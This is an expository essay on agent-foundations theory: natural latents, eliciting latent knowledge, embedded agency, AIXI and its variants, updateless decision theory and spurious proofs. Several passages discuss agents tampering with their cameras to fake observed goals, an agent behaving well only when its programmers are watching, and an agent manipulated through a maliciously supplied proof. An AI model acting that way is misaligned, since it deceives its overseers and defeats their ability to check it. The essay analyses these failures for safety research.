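People's goals refer to things in their own models too. John Wentworth, another AI alignment researcher, described this in 2020 as the pointers problem. A person who wants a forest to survive values something in her own model of the world, and an agent with a different model needs to know what that thing corresponds to. It may correspond to nothing, as it would if she cared about the peace of a ghost. In statistical terms, the forest is a latent variable, which is not observed directly but is used in a model to explain observations.

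Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when a latent variable in one model must also be present in another. Alice and Bob have different models of two observable things, *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub>, but they agree on the probabilities of everything they might observe there. Alice explains the connection between the two with a latent variable Λ, and Bob uses his own. Alice's variable is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

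- Mediation: for someone who knows Λ, *X*<sub>1</sub> provides no further information about *X*<sub>2</sub>, so *P*(*X*<sub>1</sub>, *X*<sub>2</sub> | Λ) = *P*(*X*<sub>1</sub> | Λ) *P*(*X*<sub>2</sub> | Λ).
- Redundancy: each observable is enough to determine Λ, so Λ = *f*<sub>1</sub>(*X*<sub>1</sub>) = *f*<sub>2</sub>(*X*<sub>2</sub>).

The temperature of a gas in a closed container approximately meets both conditions. Any sizeable portion of the gas reveals the temperature. For someone who knows the temperature, the molecules in one portion provide almost no further information about those in a distant portion.

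The main theorem is that Alice can guarantee that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating variable he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent. Mediation means that Bob's variable accounts for all the information *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> share. A natural latent can be determined from either observable alone, so it is part of that shared information, and Bob's variable must determine it. No weaker condition is enough, because Bob could use *X*<sub>1</sub> itself as his latent variable. This satisfies mediation, since *X*<sub>2</sub> provides no further information about *X*<sub>1</sub> once *X*<sub>1</sub> is known. Alice's variable must then be a function of *X*<sub>1</sub> and, by the same argument, of *X*<sub>2</sub>.

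The result also holds approximately. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and does the same with another 1,000 flips. All biases are equally likely at first. The two majorities usually agree, so someone who has seen one batch has on average only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other's majority (a fair coin flip has 1 bit). Since the bias also mediates exactly between the batches, the theorem guarantees that someone who knows the bias has on average at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

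On the balance, the tilt is the natural latent of two readings with no button press between them. Each reading reveals the tilt, and someone who knows the tilt learns nothing more from either reading. A, B and C all contain the tilt, although A represents it as whether two bits differ. The number of diamonds is not a natural latent, since a level balance may hold none or two. C does not contain this number. The theorem correctly identifies the tilt as the natural latent, but the designer wanted a different variable.

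Natural latents are therefore facts that leave traces in more than one place. A lamp in a sealed cellar does not qualify. Diamond as a kind of material might, because any sizeable piece of a crystal shows how its atoms are arranged. The amount of diamond is a harder case, because one piece of a stone does not show how big the rest is.

The theorem also treats the probabilities of the observations as fixed, but an agent can change them. Suppose two cameras normally both reveal whether a lamp is on. If a designer used *f*<sub>1</sub> as the goal, the agent could paste a photo over the first camera and would again be a percept maximiser. A better approach is to find the lamp in the agent's own model. The theorem guarantees that the lamp is in the model if its conditions hold, but it does not guarantee that a translation that works for normal images will still be right when a photo covers the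 lens.

### Asking the model

People might instead train a second program to answer questions about the first. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed this as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Their example is a vault that contains a diamond. A program, the predictor, has learned to forecast what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, so the owners want to know more than the forecast. They train a second program, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. They train it on cases where they believe they know the answer.

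Two kinds of reporter could do well in this training. A direct translator finds what the predictor has represented about the diamond and turns it into an answer. A human simulator works out what a person watching the camera would say and gives that answer. The two agree whenever the person would be right. When the thief uses a convincing picture, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is safe.

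Mistakes in the training data favour the simulator. Suppose the camera footage is misleading in 10 of 10,000 training cases, and the labellers get those 10 wrong. The simulator matches all 10,000 labels, while the translator matches only 9,990. More careful labelling could remove these mistakes, but the translator would then only tie with the simulator.

A preference for simple reporters does not reliably help either. The translator has to decode the predictor's ontology, so it gets longer as that ontology gets stranger. The simulator needs only the predicted images and a model of human judgement, so it may eventually be the shorter program.

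Labels would be very useful for the balance. A person who looks into both pans and finds them full can rule out the translation that swaps full pans with empty ones. But no reporter could count the diamonds from the state of C, because that state doesn't contain the information. Eliciting latent knowledge assumes that the predictor has the knowledge. The main difficulty arises in cases that people cannot check.

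### Searching for a known file

Tamsin Leake's proposal, the question–answer counterfactual interval (QACI), requires the formal goal to locate a piece of data instead of a diamond. A person receives a large file (the question) and, after a fixed interval, saves another file (the answer). The formal goal covers all hypotheses about the world, weighted by their simplicity. Within each hypothesis, it locates the question, replaces it with a different one, and returns the answer the person would then have saved. That answer can specify the utility function, so the person could use the interval to work out what counts as diamond, and nobody has to define it beforehand.

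The designers know every bit of the file, but they have no such exact description of a diamond. However, a hypothesis may store the file in any encoding, so the search needs rules for reading and replacing it. If these rules are unrestricted, some rule will find the file in any hypothesis, just as some decoding function finds diamonds in any program. Giving longer rules less weight reduces this problem. If the file consists of a million random bits, a rule that "finds" it in an empty memory must contain all those bits, so it gets a weight of about 2^-1,000,000. A rule that describes where the file really is might need only a few thousand bits.

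This makes an accidental match very unlikely, but the world may contain several genuine copies. If the search finds a backup that the person never opens, replacing it will not change the answer. Christiano's objection also applies, since a distant civilisation that knew the file could plant copies of it and control the answers that follow. A hypothesis must also represent the person in enough detail to determine how they would respond to a question they never received. A program that predicts percepts well may leave out most of this detail.

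### What an agent's choices reveal about its model

Designers may have no access to a model's inner workings, or may not know whether an agent has a model at all. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that a sufficiently capable agent must have one, and that designers can recover it from the agent's choices alone. They assume an environment with a finite number of states, where the agent can reach any state from any other and always sees the current state. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then getting the lamp to light, or a choice between several such sequences. The depth *n* of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

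Suppose that for every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Its choices then determine an estimate *P̂* of every transition probability *P*, with an error of at most

$$|\hat P-P|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a true probability of 0.8, a depth of 101 and a δ of 0.2, the limit is about 0.06.

The proof gives the agent choices that depend on the unknown probability. Suppose someone wants to know how often a switch lights a lamp. The agent can press a red button, which commits it to getting at most *k* successes in ten tries, or a blue button, which commits it to getting more than *k*. If each try lights the lamp with probability 0.8, the chance of at most seven successes is 0.32, and the chance of at most eight is 0.62. A perfect agent therefore presses blue when *k* is 7 and red when *k* is 8, and an observer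 can infer from these choices that the success rate is near 0.8.

An agent that only pursues goals for the very next step does not need a model of its environment. Richens and colleagues prove that nothing definite about the transition probabilities can be inferred even from its optimal choices. They also tested their method for recovering these probabilities on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the method's average error was still low.

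The theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state, so it shows only that the agent can predict its percepts. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent with an incomplete view would have to learn about latent variables.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and may act at random. The error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* as long as δ is below 1/2, even if all states look the same to the agent. Only the agent's first choice depends on the transition probability. After that, it can do as well as possible by moving at random, because the goals have no deadline and it will eventually reach the required states, though it may not notice when it has achieved the goal.

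But the goals in this version refer to the true states. Cifuentes points out that if they referred to observations instead, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. In the balance example, an agent that uses program C can achieve every goal about the readings, so no test of this kind would reveal how many diamonds the pans hold. Goals about the pans would require the agent to know more, and the recovered model would be in the designer's terms. However, to use this method, the designer would already need an agent that reliably pursues goals about hidden states.

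## An agent that is part of the world it models

A fact maximiser's goals depend partly on facts about its own body, sensors and computer. Suppose Mennen's formula runs on a computer that controls a robot arm, and its utility function measures diamond correctly. The arm can make 100 kilograms of diamond over the next year. The computer's circuit boards contain enough carbon for one more kilogram, but the computer stops working if the arm removes them.

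To compare plans, the formula feeds sequences of actions into each world program. Some programs pass these actions straight to the arm's motors, so they predict that the arm will keep making diamond after it dismantles the computer. An agent that relies on them expects 101 kilograms if it starts with the circuit boards and 100 if it leaves them alone. In reality, the arm would stop after the first kilogram. Other programs pass the actions through a simulated computer and predict this correctly. But if the computer has never failed, both kinds fit the robot's history equally well.

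The mistake is possible because a world program receives each action from outside, so nothing in the program has to produce it. AIXI's hypotheses have the same form. They may describe a computer in great detail, but only the actions that go in and the percepts that come out are marked as AIXI's.

An agent like this is called Cartesian, after René Descartes, who held that mind and body are distinct. The model separates the agent from its environment and connects them only by fixed input and output channels. An embedded agent is a physical part of the world it models. Demski and Garrabrant add that such an agent has to reason about itself as a physical system whose parts can change.

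A commenter under *The problem with AIXI* argues that the self-modelling problem disappears once the utility function takes the world model as input, because the function can then find the agent in the model. The robot arm is a counterexample. Its utility function could find the computer and even assign it a value, but the formula would still supply all later actions from outside the model.

### Soares's three questions

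Solomonoff's predictor is Cartesian too, since it stands outside all the programs it considers. Soares asks what the prediction task would look like for a predictor that the world itself computes, which is the problem of naturalized induction. Rob Bensinger, in *Naturalized Induction* (2020), describes the goal as an algorithm that treats itself, its data and its hypotheses as parts of the physical world. Solomonoff's task consists of a set of possible worlds, a way to score predictions and a weight for each world, and Soares finds that all three become open questions when the predictor is part of the world.

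Solomonoff can admit every program as a possible world, but almost none of them contain any given predictor. To keep only those that do, we need a test for whether a program runs a particular algorithm somewhere inside it, which Soares notes is hard to formalise. A loose test has the same flaw as unrestricted rules for finding diamonds, because a suitable decoding can find any algorithm in any program. The set of possible worlds must also include the real one. The Standard Model, the current theory of elementary particles, seems computable to any precision, but Soares points out that the world once looked Newtonian.

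It is also unclear how to score an embedded predictor. Solomonoff's predictor is scored on each bit by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the bit that arrived. With base-2 logarithms, it scores −1 for a bit to which it gave probability 1/2 and 0 for a bit it was certain of. Suppose a robot's camera returns a completely unpredictable bit each turn. The best expected score over 1,000 turns is −1,000. If the robot covers the lens, every bit is 0, and the robot can score close to 0 without learning anything about the room. Soares asks whether a predictor should get credit for making its environment easier to predict, or for building new sensors.

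The weights should presumably still favour simple worlds. But a short program might compute a vast universe with the predictor in one corner, and one would have to decide whether the bits needed to specify that corner also count towards the world's complexity. Soares expects a good answer to show how a reasoner should take its own existence into account.

### A predictor that rules out its own world

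A real computer can't run every program, so one might limit the hypotheses to programs that are shorter than *l* bits and run for at most *t* steps per turn, roughly as AIXItl does. Soares shows that the predictor then gives probability 0 to the world it is in:

1. In each turn, the predictor runs its hypotheses and compares their outputs, which takes more than *t* steps.
2. The world computes the predictor, so the world also takes more than *t* steps per turn.
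3. The predictor considers no world that takes more than *t* steps per turn.

Raising the limit does not help. There are about a million bit strings shorter than 20 bits. If each were a program that ran for 1,000 steps, the predictor would need about a billion steps per turn. With a limit of a billion steps per program, it would need about 10^15 steps per turn.

The argument depends on the assumption that the world needs at least one step for each of the predictor's steps. It also applies only to exact descriptions of the world. A smaller program could represent the predictor roughly, as a warm box that usually makes good guesses, and still forecast its percepts well. The defender of AIXI in *The problem with AIXI* makes a similar point, that a brain can think about a galaxy without being as complex as one. The possibility of approximation is more reassuring for a percept maximiser than for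 a fact maximiser, because the fact maximiser's utility function would then always rate approximate worlds.

Soares concludes that an embedded agent must reason about worlds it cannot compute. This requires a theory of logical uncertainty, which assigns probabilities to the results of calculations the agent cannot complete, such as whether a distant digit of π is a 7. In 2015 he thought no existing theory was satisfactory.

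### The Heating Up game

The computation an agent performs can also affect what it gets. In Soares's Heating Up game, a box contains ten prizes. An agent can take one prize with action P, or crack the box open and take all ten with action X. Action X requires reversing a hash, a function that is easy to compute but very hard to run backwards. If a thermometer in the box detects too much heat from the agent, the box destroys all the prizes, and the agent gets nothing whichever action it takes.

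In Hutter's framework, an agent is a function from observations to actions, and an environment is a program that receives only the actions. No such pair can represent the game. Suppose two robots both output X, but one finds it by a long search and overheats, while the other has it stored in memory and stays cool. An environment program receives the same input from both robots, so it must give them the same reward, but the game gives 0 to one and 10 to the other. Adding chance events to the environment does not help, because both robots would then have the same probability of each reward.

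Adding an action "compute for one second" and letting the environment keep track of the heat would not repair the framework. The environment would account only for computation the agent requested through that action, and AIXI plans outside the environment, where computation produces no heat. Once it knew the hash, it could find the answer during planning and output X without ever using the new action.

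Soares points out that an agent's ability to find X without overheating depends on its hardware. Suppose X is one of 2^30 codes (about 1.07 billion) and the box closes after five minutes. The robot's chip stays cool if the robot tests at most a million codes per second. At that rate it can test 300 million codes, which gives it a 28% chance of finding X. If it takes a single prize when the search fails, it can expect 0.28 × 10 + 0.72 × 1, or about 3.5 prizes. Testing four million codes per second would cover them all in time, but the heat would destroy the prizes. With a better fan, the faster search would win all ten.

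The best program thus depends on the fan, which is neither an action nor part of the agent's policy. Someone evaluating the robot would have to locate it in the world and determine what it could have done there. The second task is a problem because it is unclear what "would have happened" if a deterministic machine had acted differently.

### Choosing a program for a place in the world

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), Orseau and Ring take the designer's point of view. A designer can write any string of up to *l* bits into a machine's memory, and the world then runs and may alter that string. In simplified notation, the best agent is the string

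$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi\,:\,\ell(\pi)\le l}\;\sum_h \rho(h\mid\pi)\,u(h)$$

Here *h* is a possible future, ρ(*h* | π) is its probability if the designer writes π into the memory, and *u*(*h*) is its utility. Wyeth and Hutter, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), explain that Orseau and Ring proposed several degrees of embedding. In the most extreme, the agent is just a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe.

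This approach can handle the Heating Up game. With the ordinary fan, a program that takes one prize is worth 1, the slow search is worth about 3.5 and the fast search is worth 0, so the definition selects the slow search. The definition doesn't need a fixed boundary between the robot and the world.

But the designer must already know ρ, which includes how hot the chip gets when it runs each program. Soares objects that ρ has to contain our beliefs about the environment from the start. He thinks the definition describes the problem people face when building an embedded agent and reveals little about how the agent should form its own beliefs. AIXI also needs a prior, but Solomonoff's formula supplies one. Wyeth and Hutter think the extreme version may capture every problem of embedding, but they doubt a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

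### Bridge rules

An embedded agent also needs a bridge rule to connect its hypotheses to its percepts. Even with a detailed description of a world, the agent can't predict its next percept until a bridge rule specifies which events in that world are its percepts. A full bridge rule also specifies which events are its actions.

In *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, Bensinger illustrates this with an imaginary agent called Cai, which sees the colours cyan (C), yellow (Y) and magenta (M). So far it has seen CYYM CYYY CYCM CYYY. Cai assumes that it is the black tile at the centre of a three-by-three grid, whose tiles can be black, white or gray. It takes the four colours in each group to represent the tiles to its south, west, north and east, in that order. It cannot see the corners. Two hypotheses fit everything it has seen:

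| | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge rule | Black looks cyan, white looks yellow and gray looks magenta | The same, except that a gray tile to the north looks cyan |
| Laws of the grid | Neighbouring gray and white tiles swap shades, but in certain arrangements white tiles turn black or black tiles turn white | Neighbouring gray and white tiles swap shades, and nothing else changes |
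| Gray tiles now | 1 | 2 |

The hypotheses differ on the third group, in which the northern colour is cyan. According to A, the northern tile had turned black. According to B, it was gray and only looked cyan. They also predict different future colours, so Cai may eventually find out which is right. Until then, Cai doesn't know whether there are one or two gray tiles, which matters if its goal is to have as many as possible.

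A has the simpler bridge rule and B has the simpler laws, so the choice depends on how Cai weighs the two kinds of complexity. Suppose A needs 30 bits for its laws and 10 for its bridge rule, while B needs 18 and 20. B is 2 bits shorter in total, which makes it four times as probable as A. If each bit of a bridge rule counted double, A would have 50 bits and B 58, so A would be 256 times as probable as B.

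Bensinger notes that if an agent penalizes complicated bridge rules too little, it could believe that the universe is a single apricot whose atoms each correspond to some complex experience. If it penalizes them too much, it would conclude that the world consists of objects shaped just like its percepts. *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* warns that any permanent division between physical and bridge hypotheses risks setting the wrong penalties.

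AIXI has a fixed bridge rule, under which a percept is whatever the world program outputs. A world program could still simulate Cai's grid and then translate the tiles into colours using either A's rule or B's, so AIXI could compare the two hypotheses. But it could not consider a rule under which its own choices are events in the grid, since every program receives those choices from outside. An embedded Cai would need such a rule. It would also need a bigger grid, because a single tile is too simple to implement Cai's thinking.

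A bad bridge rule can make a fact maximiser act like a percept maximiser. In the comments on *Bridge Collapse* (2014), Bensinger considers a Cartesian agent that wants real paperclips, citing Mennen's design as an example of an agent with preferences about its environment. He warns that such an agent might alter its camera to show paperclips, believing that this changes the world. Its utility function would be correct, but the agent would be wrong about what the altered camera shows.

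### Can the agent learn that it can break?

The standard example of a Cartesian mistake is an agent that drops an anvil on its own computer to see what happens. In *The problem with AIXI*, a dialogue between himself and an invented defender of AIXI, Bensinger says it is hard to tell what AIXI would expect to see after the impact. If it had noticed that grit sometimes covers its camera lens, it might expect a clearer view once the camera was gone. Whatever it expected to see, it would still plan as if it would choose its later actions by maximising reward with an intact memory.

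A commenter on *Bridge Collapse* doubts that the distinction between Cartesian and embedded agents is so fundamental. The commenter argues that an ordinary agent can represent its own destruction as a state of the world in which it can never again gain reward. It will also learn a model of its own body if that helps explain its observations, provided it can do so without a fatal accident. The commenter compares this to how people start out as intuitive dualists but still learn that drugs and injuries affect the mind.

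This reply works well for the robot arm. Suppose that programs that pass the actions through a simulated computer are 20 bits longer than programs that send them straight to the motors. The longer programs start with about a millionth of the weight of the shorter ones. Technicians then briefly switch off different parts of the computer, and each time some of the arm's joints stop responding. If the shorter programs need 5 extra bits to list each of these results as an exception, the two kinds have equal weight after four tests. After five, the programs with the simulated computer have 32 times as much weight, and they predict that removing the circuit boards will stop the arm.

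However, the agent learns this from the tests only if its history records the actions that the formula would have chosen, rather than the commands that the computer sent. Suppose a magnet near the computer changes the command "right" to "left". If the history records the command sent, every world program receives "left" and correctly predicts that the arm will move left, so the agent learns nothing about magnets. If the history records the formula's choice, the programs receive "right", and those that include the magnet's effect gain weight.

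In the dialogue, AIXI's defender proposes training it further by punishing it a little whenever it approaches a cliff or lifts an anvil. The defender argues that a Solomonoff predictor should generalise very well from such examples. Bensinger replies that some dangers give no warning, and that AIXI would learn to predict when its programmers will press the punishment button. It might then ignore a danger they had not noticed, or go to the cliff when nobody was watching.

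The defender also suggests adding world programs that halt, so that AIXI can represent the end of its percepts. Bensinger answers that a program with a special rule for halting is longer than one that continues, and AIXI's experience can't favour the longer program because its percepts have never stopped. This objection is weaker if AIXI has learned from partial damage, since total failure may then follow from a rule it already uses.

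AIXI already gives some probability to receiving no further percept. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets this as the agent's estimate of its chance of death. Whether the agent tries to stay alive also depends on the range of its rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and death brings no further reward, the agent has a reason to stay alive. Subtracting 1 from every reward would not change the behaviour of an agent with a fixed lifespan, but an agent that could die earlier would lose up to one point in each cycle it survived, so it would have a reason to die.

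People also learn about death by watching others die. But if AIXI saw an identical robot destroyed, its own percepts would continue, and it has no hypothesis that describes both robots as machines running AIXI. One reader suggests that two identical robots might recognise each other if they had first studied themselves in mirrors. Another replies that a full model of AIXItl is too large to be one of AIXItl's hypotheses, as in Soares's argument. In a stronger version of the suggestion, several AIXItl robots can also read one another's percepts. The shortest explanation might then be that the same kind of machine computes all of them. Even a rough model of that machine might be enough for the robots to avoid anvils.

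Upgrades are harder to learn about than damage. The formula assumes that the agent will always choose the best action given its history, which implies that a faster processor could not improve its choices. A robot that only approximates the formula would benefit from a faster processor, but if it planned under that assumption, it would see no reason to install one.

### Predicting actions and percepts together

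The simplest way to bring AIXI's actions into its model is to predict them by the same method as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. It treats its whole history as one sequence, in which actions and percepts alternate, and applies Solomonoff's distribution ξ to all of it. If *h* is the history so far, the probability of percept *e* after action *a* is

$$P(e\mid h,a)=\frac{\xi(h\,a\,e)}{\xi(h\,a)}$$

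Joint AIXI then chooses its actions to maximise expected reward, as AIXI does, so it is still a percept maximiser. But it treats its own actions as evidence about the world. Suppose two hypotheses are equally probable. In one, the robot goes left with probability 0.9 and the lamp is on. In the other, it goes left with probability 0.1 and the lamp is off. When joint AIXI considers going left, it assigns probability 0.9 to the lamp being on. AIXI would keep the probability at 0.5 because it doesn't treat its actions as evidence.

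Wyeth and Hutter test joint AIXI's predictions in about the simplest environment possible. In each cycle, the agent outputs 0 or 1, and the environment returns the same number as the reward. AIXI predicts these rewards well. A program that copies the action has a fixed positive weight from the start, and no percept ever contradicts it, so the probability that AIXI gives to the whole series of correct rewards never falls below a fixed positive number.

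Joint AIXI can fail here. Wyeth and Hutter use an earlier theorem about Solomonoff prediction to show that, for some sequences of actions, the probability joint AIXI assigns to the correct reward falls below some fixed number less than 1 infinitely often. That probability therefore does not converge to 1, and the probability of the whole series of rewards tends to 0. If the fixed number were 0.9, 50 such failures would reduce the probability of the series to at most 0.9^50, or about 0.005.

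The proof assumes that an adversary chooses the actions. Wyeth and Hutter consider this worst case because joint AIXI's choices do not come from the distribution it uses to predict them, so they could not find a useful guarantee about those choices. A harmful action sequence must be uncomputable, and joint AIXI might never produce one, so the theorem does not prove that joint AIXI would behave badly when it chooses its own actions.

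Wyeth and Hutter remove this failure by rescaling Solomonoff's probabilities for the next symbol, which can add up to less than 1, so that they add up to exactly 1. For example, 0.6 and 0.2 become 0.75 and 0.25. The probability of the correct percept then converges to 1 in every deterministic, computable environment that keeps producing percepts, even if an adversary chooses the actions.

This result also implies that the agent learns not to expect the wrong reward even without rescaling. If the rescaled probability of the correct reward tends to 1, the original probability of the wrong one must tend to 0. The original agent's error is to assign almost all the probability it withholds from the correct reward to the possibility that no further percept will arrive. Martin and colleagues interpret this as the agent continuing to give a substantial probability to its own death, although it never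 dies.

Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the positive result extends to environments that involve chance, but they leave the question open. They see the difficulty of proving anything about joint AIXI as a justification for Hutter's original decision to treat actions separately. Other approaches change more of the theory. Reflective oracles let an agent's hypotheses include agents like itself, and Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism departs further from AIXI.

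## The agent's own choice as one of the facts

AIXI predicts the result of an action by feeding that action into a world program. Suppose a robot can take a five-dollar note or a ten-dollar note, and its utility is the money it ends up with. For a Cartesian robot, the world program is a function *W* with *W*(5) = 5 and *W*(10) = 10. The robot runs *W* once for each action, compares the results and takes the ten. Mennen's fact maximiser does the same, because his formula changes only what the utility function takes as input.

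A world program that contains the robot's own code has no such input. It runs the robot's decision program *A* as a subroutine and then computes what follows. Let *A*() be the action that *A* returns and *W*() the resulting utility. Both values are fixed, like the millionth digit of π. If *A* returns 10, there is no run of the world program in which it returns 5, so what the robot would have got by taking the five is undefined until someone supplies a definition.

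An outside observer could replace *A* with a program that returns 5 and run the world again. But if the world also contains a second machine running *A*, or a person who has worked out what *A* will do, the observer must decide whether the machine's output or the person's prediction changes too. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an observer who can swap one agent for another has already solved most of the problem by dividing the world into an agent and everything else.

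### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) proposed a way for an agent to choose without a free input. The agent knows its own code and considers what would follow if that code returned one output instead of another. Every program that calls the code as a subroutine would receive that output. The choice would also affect programs that don't call the code but are logically tied to it, such as a differently written program that always gives the same output. Dai calls these effects logical consequences, and his agent chooses the output whose logical consequences it likes best. The proposal later became known as updateless decision theory (UDT).

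Dai's agent is a fact maximiser. Its designer gives it a list of world programs and a utility function over their execution histories, which are complete records of what the programs do when they run. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the expected utility of returning output *y* on input *x* as

$$EU_x(y)=\sum_{E}M(x,y,E)\,U(E)$$

Here *E* contains one execution history for each world program, and *M*(*x*, *y*, *E*) is the probability that the programs would run as *E* describes if the agent returned *y* on input *x*. The agent returns the *y* with the highest expected utility. For simplicity, Dai describes this as a brute-force search. As in Mennen's formula, the utility function can depend on anything that happens inside a world program, but the action now appears only in *M* and is no longer an argument of that program.

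This removes part of the need for a bridge rule. Nobody has to specify which event in the world counts as the agent's action, because the choice affects whatever depends logically on the agent's output. The agent has to discover these dependencies itself.

The theory is "updateless" because the agent does not discard world programs when it receives an input. Dai illustrates this with counterfactual mugging. An agent has $100, and a reliable predictor tosses a coin. After heads, the predictor asks the agent for the $100. After tails, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. An agent that pays when asked ends up with nothing after heads and $10,100 after tails, or $5,050 on average. An agent that refuses always has $100. Dai's agent pays even after it learns that the coin landed heads, because its utility function still counts the run with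 tails.

In ordinary learning problems, the theory can give the same results as Bayesian updating. In another of Dai's examples, an agent predicts the colours of balls drawn from an urn with five red and five white balls. The best policy is to give red a probability equal to the share of red balls among those left, as Bayes' rule does.

Dai later changed the theory so that the agent chooses a complete mapping from inputs to outputs. Suppose two copies of a robot wake up, one in room 1 and one in room 2, and each can press a red or a blue button. They earn a prize only if they press different buttons. A robot that optimises its output for room 1 alone must guess what the same code would do in room 2, and both copies may press red. A robot that compares whole mappings can choose "red in room 1, blue in room 2", and each copy then presses the button that the mapping gives for its room.

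The theory requires the designer to supply the world programs and the preferences over their runs. Dai says that faithfully translating preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs is a major open problem, and it includes ontology identification. The designer must also supply *M*, which Dai calls a "mathematical intuition". *M* has to handle logical uncertainty, even about results that depend on outputs the agent will never give. The theory therefore leaves to *M* the question of what would happen if the agent acted otherwise.

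### Löb's theorem

One way to make *M* precise is to replace it with proofs. A proof-based agent proves statements of the form "if *A*() = *a*, then *W*() = *u*" in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. It then takes the action with the highest proven utility.

In formal logic, "if *P*, then *Q*" is true whenever *P* is false. For an agent that takes the five, "if *A*() = 10, then *W*() = 0" and "if *A*() = 10, then *W*() = 1,000,000" are therefore both vacuously true. These statements would be harmless if the agent could prove them only after it had chosen, but a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955 shows that the proofs can come before the choice.

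Let □*P* mean that the formal system can prove *P*. Löb's theorem is

$$\Box(\Box P\to P)\to\Box P$$

By Löb's theorem, if a system can prove the statement "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", then it can prove *P*. A system that could prove this statement for every *P* would therefore prove every *P*, including 0 = 1. So a consistent system can't prove that everything it proves is true, which also makes it hard for an agent to trust a successor that reasons in the same way.

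Löb's theorem makes some self-fulfilling statements provable. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) applies this to a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player is a program that cooperates if it can prove that the other will. The formal system can verify from the programs' code that if "both cooperate" is provable, both will cooperate. By Löb's theorem, "both cooperate" is then provable, so both programs find a proof and cooperate.

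### The five-and-ten problem

The same reasoning can lead an agent to take the smaller note. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that knows its own code and the code of the world, and follows these rules:

1. Search for a long time for proofs of statements of the form "if *A*() = 5, then *W*() = *x*, and if *A*() = 10, then *W*() = *y*", where *x* and *y* can be 0, 5 or 10.
2. If the search finds a proof with *x* greater than *y*, take the five.
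3. Otherwise, take the ten.

The world program simply returns the value of the note. One would expect the agent to find no proof in favour of the five and to take the ten. But let *P* be the statement "if *A*() = 5, then *W*() = 5, and if *A*() = 10, then *W*() = 0". The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose *P* has a proof that is short enough for the agent to find.
2. The search finds this proof, or another in favour of the five, so the agent takes the five.
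3. The world program returns 5, so the first half of *P* is true.
4. *A*() = 10 is false, so the second half of *P* is vacuously true.
5. A proof of *P* would therefore make *P* true. The formal system can check this from the code of the two programs, so it proves □*P* → *P*.
6. By Löb's theorem, the system proves *P*.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

Every statement the agent proves is true. It takes the five because it can prove that taking the ten would yield nothing, and that statement is true only because it takes the five. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Giving the agent more time to think doesn't help, since the failure occurs whenever the search is long enough.

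This agent treats its options unequally, because a proof can make it take the five but not the ten. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows that the problem can also affect an agent that finds one utility for each action and takes the action with the highest. Suppose the system can prove "*A*() = 5". It can then also prove that the agent does not take the ten, and hence "if *A*() = 10, then *W*() = 0". If the agent finds this proof before the proof that the ten is worth 10, it compares 5 with 0 and takes the five. Because a proof of "*A*() = 5" would thus lead the agent to take the five, Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists.

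This version requires the formal system to represent the order in which the agent searches for proofs. Without that information, the system could not prove that the agent would find the spurious proof first.

Someone who controls the order in which an agent finds proofs can also control the agent. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* considers an agent that accepts a proof from outside and acts on it after checking that it is valid. A malicious proof searcher can give it a spurious proof in favour of a bad action, and checking does not protect the agent because the proof contains no error.

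### Changing the order of the search

One repair is to look for short proofs first. This works in the simple world with two notes, where the honest proofs are very short, so the agent takes the ten. But it can fail if the world program reaches the same results through a long calculation, because an honest proof has to follow that calculation and a spurious proof can bypass it. Demski and Garrabrant note that spurious proofs don't get much longer when the world gets harder to predict, so searching for short proofs first doesn't guarantee in general that the agent will find an honest proof before a spurious one.

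Ordering the search by utility works better. Benson-Tilsen's agent has an oracle, an imaginary device that tells it whether any statement is provable. For each action, the agent goes through a list of possible utilities and records the first one it can prove. If the system could prove that the agent does not take the ten, every utility for the ten would be provable, and the agent would record whichever came first on the list.

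Suppose the list for the five starts with 5. If the list for the ten starts with 0, a proof that the agent won't take the ten would make the agent record 0 for the ten and take the five. The proof would make its own conclusion true, so by Löb's theorem it exists. If the list for the ten starts with 10 instead, the same proof would make the agent record 10 and take the ten, so its conclusion would be false. A sound system proves only true statements, so it cannot contain such a proof, and the agent takes the ten.

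Benson-Tilsen proves that starting every list with the highest possible utility is the only order that guarantees the best action, whatever the actions are worth. The result assumes that the world responds only to what the agent does and that the system can prove the true utility of each action.

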